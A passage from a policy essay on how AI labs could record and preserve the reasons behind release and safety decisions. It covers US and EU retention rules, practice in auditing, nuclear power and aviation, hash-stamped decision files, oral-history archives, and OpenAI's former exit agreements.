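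New York's law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from public records requests, and it includes no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster notes. But a new state office can consider further reporting requirements, including requirements to report information after a serious incident. If the office required labs to file a short record within days of a major decision, they would gain little by deleting their own copy.

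### The EU's law and its code of practice

The EU's rules cover more and let regulators see more. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the testing process and results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain, including the reasons for key design choices, though these are different from decisions to release a model. Providers based outside the EU must also have a representative there who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

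Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask providers for further information, and its request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's limit for a single violation. But the fines apply to answers given to the regulator, so they wouldn't cover a misleading blog post.

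The closest thing to a duty to record reasons is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts drafted. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory that releases one of the most capable models must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgement, and how it decided to go ahead.

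The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the additional documentation for these models to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. Under that measure, signatories keep descriptions of their tests and safeguards and track key decisions about risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives ten years as the minimum period for keeping detailed safety records. The public may see only summaries, and only when publishing them would help reduce risk.

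A signatory may leave information about key decisions scattered across its files and compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but a list compiled in 2030 about a 2027 decision is partly a retrospective account, so the office should also ask for the original documents. The report sent before release is better evidence, but the company still writes it to persuade a regulator and is unlikely to volunteer that it hurried because a rival was about to launch.

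| Rule | Records a company must keep | For how long | Who may see them | Does it cover reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unredacted information behind published safety documents | Five years | No specific right of access | For redactions and framework changes, not releases |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | Five years | No specific right of access | The same |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including test results | Ten years for a non-EU company's representative | AI Office and national authorities | For design choices |
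| EU code, safety chapter | Tests, safeguards and key decisions about risk | At least ten years for detailed records | AI Office | Yes, including why the company went ahead |

Not every lab has accepted the code in the last row. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

### Stricter rules in other industries

American stockbrokers must keep far more of their everyday communications than AI labs do. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires them to keep business messages, including internal memos, for at least three years. They must store electronic records in a form nobody can alter, or in a system that can recreate the original and shows who changed it and when. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because it had not kept business messages that staff, including managers, had exchanged on personal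 phones.

The record-keeping rules for auditors are the most useful model for safety decisions. After Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, Congress made auditors keep their working papers, and the SEC set the period at seven years. The papers must include evidence that conflicts with the auditor's final conclusions. The auditors' oversight board also requires a record of serious disagreements within the team and how they were resolved. A 2024 rule change by the board cut the time auditors have to complete the file after issuing a report from 45 days to 14. After that deadline, they may not remove anything, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and a reason.

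Nuclear power plants must keep records of who carried out each inspection or test, what they found, whether it was acceptable, and what they did about any defect. If an American operator changes a plant without asking the regulator for a licence amendment, it must write down why it didn't need one. It keeps its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, which can be several decades. The requirement to give a written reason for not seeking a review suits AI labs well. Such a note about GPT-4 Turbo would have preserved whatever advice Altman had in mind.

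Cockpit voice recorders collect evidence without relying on anyone to write it down, but they eventually record over it. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, nobody stopped the recorder in time after landing, and its two-hour loop erased what the pilots had said during the emergency. Later that year, Congress required a switch to 25-hour recorders.

Pilots accept the microphones partly because the law restricts how others use the recordings. American accident investigators may release relevant parts of a transcript to the public, but not the audio, and the aviation regulator doesn't use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

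Stock trades and reactor inspections follow a known form, but AI labs often make safety decisions in loose conversations over several weeks. Applying the stockbrokers' rule to labs would preserve those conversations but leave a reviewer with millions of messages. The auditors' approach, which requires a short file that includes the contrary evidence, seems a better model.

### A minimum file for a release decision

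A lab could record an important decision in two or three pages, with links to the longer documents. Here is a file for an imaginary model that its developer plans to release on 4 March:

| Entry | Example | What a later reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Release on 4 March; release on 18 March with a better filter; wait for more tests. A rival may launch on 10 March | Whether the company had a real choice, and how much competition mattered |
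| Test results then available | Cyberattack tests complete; bioweapons tests 80% complete, with links to the results | What the company knew before launch |
| Dissents | One tester wants to wait for the remaining 20% | Whether "we decided" hides an objection |
| Approver | The head of research approves the model, but not its new voice feature | Who was responsible, and for exactly what |
| Time stamp | 3 March, 4:20 p.m. | Whether the file predates the outcome |
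| Later edits | 9 March: an engineer corrects a test date; the old text stays visible | Whether anyone changed the story afterwards |

The approver's entry should list each approved feature, so that nobody mistakes approval of the model for approval of everything built on it, as may have happened with GPT-4. The list of options should include the earliest date the company could have released the model if nobody had raised a safety concern. Outsiders don't know that date for the first Claude.

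Labs would need such files for delays, pauses and changes to their safety frameworks as well as releases. A record limited to releases, which regulators already ask about, would miss the decisions companies later boast about. Each new file should also cite the previous one on the same model, so that readers can see whether the stated reason for a delay has changed, for example from "chips are late" in May to "safety tests" in July.

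Somebody has to close the record to further changes before the outcome is known, preferably before the launch. Keeping it for at least ten years would be sensible, since the argument over GPT-2 began after six years.

### Proving that nobody changed the file

A company could still rewrite its file in 2029 and put a 2027 date on it. It can rule this out, without showing the file to anyone in 2027, by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a public formula calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. Even capitalizing one letter produces a completely different code. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

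The company would calculate the hash on the day it closes the file and send only the hash to an independent body, such as a national archive, which would record the date. If a dispute arises in 2029, the company gives the file to a reviewer, who calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file existed by the deposit date and nobody has altered it since.

Nobody can work backwards from the hash to read the file, but an outsider could guess a short text and check whether its hash matches. A phrase like "no dissents" is easy to guess because there are few ways to write it. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the hash, as long as it keeps the number with the file.

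A dishonest company might try to prepare two different files with the same hash and reveal whichever one suited it later. With SHA-256, the best general method needs about $2^{128}$ attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds} \approx 10 \text{ trillion years}$$

Mathematicians could still find a shortcut for making two different files with the same hash, as they did for an older formula, SHA-1. Researchers produced such a pair in 2017. Depositing hashes from two unrelated formulas would give some protection, and the archive could add new hashes as better formulas appear.

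A company could cheat much more easily by depositing two contradictory files on the same day, one citing safety and the other cost, and later producing only the convenient one. The archive should therefore number each company's deposits, and a reviewer should ask to see all of them. If deposits 41 and 43 concern the March release and the company can't find 42, the reviewer will know that a file is missing and that it may concern the same release.

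The company can also calculate a separate hash for each entry and deposit the list of hashes. It could then prove that a tester objected on 3 March without revealing the details of a bioweapons test.

A hash can't be used to check whether the file was true when the company wrote it. It is also useless if the company loses the file, so it can only supplement a retention rule. But it could have helped with the Karnofsky vote. If whoever took the notes had deposited a hash that evening, nobody could now suggest that they wrote or changed them later, although people could still argue about whether they had heard him correctly.

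### Cost, security, privacy and candour

A large lab would need little staff time to keep these files. Suppose it makes 25 such decisions a year, and each file takes two hours from each of five people plus ten hours from the person who assembles it. That is 500 hours, less than a third of one employee's working year. The delay may be a bigger problem than the labour, particularly during an emergency, when a company should switch off a dangerous model first and write the file the next day. The burden would be greater for small developers, which is a reason to limit the duty to large ones, as California does with most of its rules.

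Security is a more serious objection. A file that explains which safeguards failed would be valuable to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, and storing several years of these files together means a single theft could expose them all. A lab can reduce the risk by storing the dangerous test details separately and keeping the main file short. It only has to send the hash to an independent archive, so the archive doesn't hold another copy that someone could steal.

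Keeping everything would also harm people who had no part in the decision. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, and its duty to keep preserving new conversations ended that September. A decision file can leave out users' conversations but needs the names of employees who objected. Those employees could face harassment or trouble finding another job if the file leaked, so a lab could list them by role and keep their names under seal.

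The hardest objection to strict retention rules is that people write less candidly when they expect others to read it. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email, which suggests he might have written a milder one, or none, if he had known it would end up in a courtroom. Staff at a lab with strict rules could keep the files uncontroversial and have all their real arguments by phone.

Some evidence from the US Federal Reserve suggests that people speak less candidly when they know their words will be published. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings for years, but most members didn't know that staff kept the transcripts. When this became public in 1993, the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's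 interest-rate proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found that less experienced members conformed more, but they came better prepared too, and the researchers judged the overall effect to be mildly positive. Central bankers are less likely than AI executives to be sued over a remark, so the loss of candour at a lab could be greater.

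Legislators could borrow a partial solution from aviation by barring regulators from using a decision file to punish the decision it describes, while letting them use it to check the company's later public statements. An engineer could then write "we are releasing this with 20% of the tests unfinished" without giving prosecutors evidence against that decision, but the file could still be used against an executive who later claimed that the tests were complete. Victims of an accident would reasonably object if the rule also kept the file out of their lawsuits, so the protection should probably cover only government fines.

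Reviewers can also watch for signs that staff have stopped being frank. If a lab's last forty files list no dissents, its employees either agree unusually often or have learned to leave that entry blank. A reviewer could find out which by asking some of them privately.

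## What independent oral histories could add

If a tester decides not to object to a launch, even a lab with good files will have no dissent on record, so someone has to ask the tester about it. An *oral history* is a recorded interview with a participant. The interviewer uses documents to prepare for it, then deposits it in an archive for later researchers. By contrast, readers of Farrow and Marantz's article on Altman see only the parts of the interviews that the reporters chose to print.

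### Reasons and fears that stay out of the files

Company records are often less complete than outsiders expect. In the mid-2000s, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) interviewed more than 120 people at 15 large American companies, according to Physics Today's *Industrial physics practices highlighted*. *History of Physicists in Industry* (Anderson and Butler, 2008) reports that only a third were certain they could recover records more than five years old. At least four companies deleted email automatically after 30 to 90 days, and a scientist at one of them thought the company kept email indefinitely.

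Laboratory scientists mentioned informal communication, such as conversations, phone calls and email, about one and a half times as often as formal communication, such as reports. Those who had earned their doctorates before 1970 mentioned it more than three times as often. The most experienced people, whose opinions may matter most in a decision, may therefore leave the fewest formal records. Staff at an AI lab probably write more down than physicists did twenty years ago, because they work in chat programs, but this helps only if the lab keeps the chats.

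Charles Weiner, a historian at MIT, showed what interviews can add when he began recording people in 1975 who were still arguing about recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes between species. Leading biologists had called for a voluntary pause on such experiments in 1974. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they decided to lift the pause and write safety rules. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a history of the project, reports that Weiner's team interviewed 122 people in four years, including 36 of the 155 who attended Asilomar. They also interviewed politicians, activists and journalists. The National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, both federal agencies, helped pay for the work.

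In June 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory to do such experiments, and warned of Frankenstein. Less than a year later, he told Weiner's colleague Rae Goodell that he had chosen the comparison because it got the story into the news: "So I played Frankenstein to the high heavens." A politician would be unlikely to admit that motive in a press release.

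Some biologists had doubts about the laboratory but said little because they feared colleagues would shun them or dismiss them as left-wing cranks. In a transcript of the hearing, their silence looks like agreement. The official transcript was also full of errors, which Weiner found by comparing it with his own videotape.

### What Kuhn's physicists could not remember

Interviews are much less useful for finding out where an idea came from. Between 1961 and 1964, Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, led a project that recorded more than 200 interviews with 100 people about the origins of quantum physics. Most of them were in their seventies or eighties, and Kuhn asked about work they had done over forty years earlier. Potters (2026) recounts in *Why would you expect me to remember that?* that Kuhn found the results frustrating.

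Kuhn and his colleague John Heilbron suspected Niels Bohr had worked out a detailed model of the atom before he saw how to connect it to the light that hydrogen gives off. Bohr called their questions "silly" and insisted he couldn't have done any significant work on models at that stage, but documents found later showed that he had. Bohr had no obvious reason to hide this. Kuhn and Heilbron thought later physics had made the abandoned work hard for him even to imagine.

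A lab may reject a proposal to release a model to everyone on day one. If a later disaster makes that proposal look absurd, the lab's research head could forget it and sincerely deny that anyone made it. An interviewer therefore needs to ask about rejected options before anyone knows how the chosen one turned out.

Kuhn's physicists were much better at describing the people and institutions around them, but Kuhn didn't always follow up. When James Franck mentioned reading Bohr's paper in hospital as a soldier in the First World War, Kuhn returned to the subject of the atom instead of asking how the paper had reached Franck there. At an AI lab, questions such as "who could have stopped the launch?" and "who spoke to whom afterwards?" will probably get more reliable answers than "where did the idea of waiting come from?"

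### How to conduct an interview

AIP recommends two hours of research for each hour of interview. It prefers a historian to a familiar colleague as interviewer, because colleagues leave much of their shared knowledge unsaid. A session normally lasts two or three hours.

Interviewers should ask open questions before showing documents. Suppose a tester says that nobody objected to a launch, and the interviewer then shows them an email in which the tester asked for two more weeks. The recording contains the tester's unprompted memory, the email and the tester's explanation of the difference. If the interviewer had shown the email first, the tester would probably have built an account around it, and nobody would know what they remembered unprompted.

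The historian of physics Lillian Hoddeson wrote about this kind of contradiction in *The conflict of memories and documents* (2006). In Leber's summary, Hoddeson distinguishes the "mask", a person's public self-presentation, from the "face" behind it. An interviewer can get past the mask by using documents skilfully and by mixing sympathy with confrontation. This takes judgement, because a witness who feels ambushed may stop talking. But a document can also remind a witness of something they have forgotten, and only a living author can explain what they meant by an ambiguous sentence.

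People should give their accounts separately before any group interview. *Where Do We Fit?*, an article on research interviews, notes that remembering in a group can be valuable but can also hinder or colour individual memories.

After the interview, the archive sends the transcript to the interviewee for corrections. This catches misheard names, but it also lets people soften what they said, so the archive should keep the original recording and show every change. The interviewee then signs an agreement that sets who may use the interview and when. The agreement can include an *embargo*, a period during which the interview stays closed. The University at Albany still restricts some interviews in one of its collections because nobody obtained the signed forms.

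AIP doesn't consider an interview complete until someone has arranged to preserve the person's papers. Lab employees can't just hand over their files, which usually belong to the company. But they can tell the interviewer which documents existed and who had them, and an outside reviewer could then ask the lab for each one by name.

### The Belfast tapes

A court can override an archive's promise to keep an interview closed. Between 2001 and 2006, interviewers for a Boston College project recorded former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The interviewees signed a form that included a promise to keep their tapes closed until they died, unless they agreed otherwise. The project director's contract with the college limited this promise "to the extent American law allows", but the interviewees' form did not include those words.

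In 2011, British authorities investigating the 1972 murder of Jean McConville asked the United States for the tapes under a treaty on legal cooperation, and American prosecutors subpoenaed them. The college contested the subpoenas in part, and the director and one of the interviewers challenged them separately. A federal appeals court rejected the two men's case in 2012. A year later, it cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over under one subpoena from 85 to 11.

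Prosecutors in Belfast tried to use interview tapes against Ivor Bell, a former republican, but the judge excluded the tapes as unreliable, and the court cleared him in 2019. The judge criticised the interviewer's bias and leading questions. He also thought that the promise to keep the interviews secret until the speaker's death had left the speaker as free to lie as to tell the truth.

The case shows the risks of secrecy as well as of subpoenas. A long embargo may encourage frightened witnesses to speak, but witnesses who expect that no one will ever contradict them have less reason to be careful. An archive for AI labs should tell interviewees plainly that a court could order the release of their interviews. Anyone who wants to describe a possible crime should talk to a lawyer before recording.

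### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's former employees had a strong financial reason to refuse such an interview. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, Vox, 17 May 2024) described an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

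The next day, Altman apologised and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said OpenAI had never taken any back, but that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have", as Gizmodo quotes him. A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents that made the apology harder to accept. One, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, was part of the incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reports that several passages gave the company sweeping powers over that equity. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But according to a Vox passage that Hasnain quotes, Kwon had signed a separation letter that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60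 days to keep their equity. In two other cases, Vox found that the exit documents expired after only seven days.

The documents show that Altman had the chance to know about the clause, though Gizmodo went further and concluded that they "suggest Altman did know". Chief executives sign a lot of paperwork that their lawyers prepare, and Altman may have signed this without reading it. He may also have meant that he didn't know how staff were using the clause. The email that sent him the incorporation papers would help clarify what he knew, especially if it summarised the terms. The evidence about Kwon is stronger, because the letter stated the condition in plain language and a lawyer signed it.

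OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from the clauses they had signed, except mutual ones, and told them it would not cancel their vested equity. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained such clauses. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

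These changes let people criticise the company, but did not end their ordinary duty to keep its secrets. A former OpenAI tester can now say that a launch was reckless, but may still risk a lawsuit for revealing the test results that would prove it. The episode is also a reason to distrust silence, because before May 2024 an outsider could easily have assumed that OpenAI's former staff were quiet because they had few complaints.

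### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to an authority. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not interviews with a historian. An engineer who overhears an alarming conversation at work may not be covered by this law, though older laws protect any California employee who reports a suspected crime to the government.

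A 2016 US law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation, but it wouldn't cover an oral history deposit. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they protect public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

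An oral history programme would need written permission from each lab, including a promise not to sue or punish anyone for describing a named decision to the archive. The lab could ask the archive to seal dangerous technical details for longer, but it could not delete anything or learn who had said what. Without this permission, interviewers would have to rely on former employees and steer them away from confidential material, which often includes the most useful facts.

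### A programme for AI labs

It is unclear whether any museum, university or archive is systematically interviewing AI lab staff about safety decisions. One could be doing so under embargo without announcing it. The Computer History Museum in California has relevant experience and holds more than a thousand recorded interviews about computing. In 2025, with Google's agreement, it published the original code of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program from 2012.

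University libraries have also documented young industries. The Bancroft Library at the University of California, Berkeley, began a programme on biotechnology that covers company scientists as well as academics. But the library had no coordinated programme before a new director arrived in 1995, nearly two decades after the first gene-splicing companies opened.

An independent university or museum should hold the recordings. A lab could run its own programme, as the glassmaker Corning did when it videotaped its inventors, but company archives tend to close when money is short. Anderson and Butler report that Texas Instruments shut its archive after about ten years. Foundations could pay for the work, or the labs could contribute to a common fund that gave them no say over questions or interviewees.

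The archive should cover every major release, delay and safety policy change at the participating labs, because choosing only dramatic cases would give later historians a distorted picture. For each decision, it would invite the executive who approved it, anyone known to have objected, a safety tester, and someone from finance or infrastructure who knew whether the model was ready. The archive should fill the remaining places at random from the meeting invitations, including junior staff. Keuck and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Research Interviews in Historical Practice*, observe that key players often repeat accounts they have already written down, while technicians and others in the background often provide fresher insights.

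Interviewing more people makes it much more likely that an oral history will uncover hidden dissent. Suppose three of the twelve people at a launch meeting privately opposed the launch, and each would admit it to an interviewer half the time. Interviewers who spoke to four of the twelve at random would have a 43% chance of hearing at least one objection. The chance would rise to 71% with eight interviews and 88% with all twelve.

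| Interview | Timing | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within a month of the decision, if possible before its results are known | Record reasons, rejected options, objections and the odds people would give of serious harm |
| Second | Three years later | Ask the same questions before showing the first transcript |
| Exit | Within six months of leaving the lab | Ask what the person felt unable to say as an employee |

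Everything would stay closed until five years after the decision. The argument over GPT-2 came six years after the decision, so the recordings would be open before a similar one. Interviewees could choose a longer period, up to fifteen years, or let a named reviewer read their interview earlier. The archive would publish how many people it invited and how many refused. De Chadarevian once met so many refusals about a single project that they became the story. If seven of eight people decline to discuss one launch and nobody declines to discuss the next, a reviewer should find out why, though a refusal doesn't show that someone has something to hide.

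The cost would be modest for such a rich industry. If five labs each made two such decisions a year, and the archive interviewed eight people about each decision for two hours apiece, it would record 160 hours. If each recorded hour took 40 hours of research, travel, transcription and checking, the work would take 6,400 hours a year, or three to four full-time staff. At $150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $530,000 a year, and later interviews would add to this. For comparison, AIP planned to spend $600,000 over three years on its industrial study, according to Physics Today's *Industrial Science as History* (2003).

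Getting the labs to agree may be harder than finding the money. Of the companies AIP first approached, only Boeing refused, but AIP asked about research and record-keeping, not about decisions that might end up in court. A lab that is proud of its restraint has more reason to agree, so Anthropic's training delay would be a good first subject.

### Would interviews only add more self-serving stories?

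A fair objection is that labs already produce plenty of flattering recollections, and an archive would make these look more respectable. *The Perils of Autobiography*, a 2026 study of writing about the psychologist Carl Rogers, finds that historians relied heavily on his recollections and rarely checked them. Rogers himself wrote that a person's memory of their own dynamics is "often decidedly inadequate".

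Weiner's collection had a similar problem. Leber argues that it helped turn the Cambridge dispute into a legend about democratic control of science, though the city's hearings had less influence than the legend suggests. Weiner wanted to show that science and politics were inseparable, and his questions reflected this. Sheldon Krimsky, one of the historians who used the collection, had sat on the citizens' board that reviewed Harvard's plans.

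But the collection also contains much of the evidence against the legend. Leber quotes from it Vellucci's admission about Frankenstein and an interview in which the biologist George Wald said the labels "left" and "right" fitted the two sides poorly. Goodell, who had conducted many of the interviews, was already criticising the legend in 1979. The same collection could be used to correct the legend because Weiner's team had recorded people who disagreed with one another and had kept what they said.

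An archive of AI lab interviews would need the same variety. If a communications department coached ten employees, their ten matching interviews would be worth little more than one. Repeating the interviews would help somewhat, because the archive would record any change in the reasons an executive gives. The first interview may fix a story in the executive's mind, but if it took place before the outcome was known, at least the outcome didn't shape that story.

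An executive's explanation of a motive in a recorded interview deserves little more weight than the same explanation in a blog post until a document or an independent witness supports it. A tester who was overruled may be biased too, but if the tester remembers sending a warning on the Tuesday before the launch, a reviewer knows which email to ask for.
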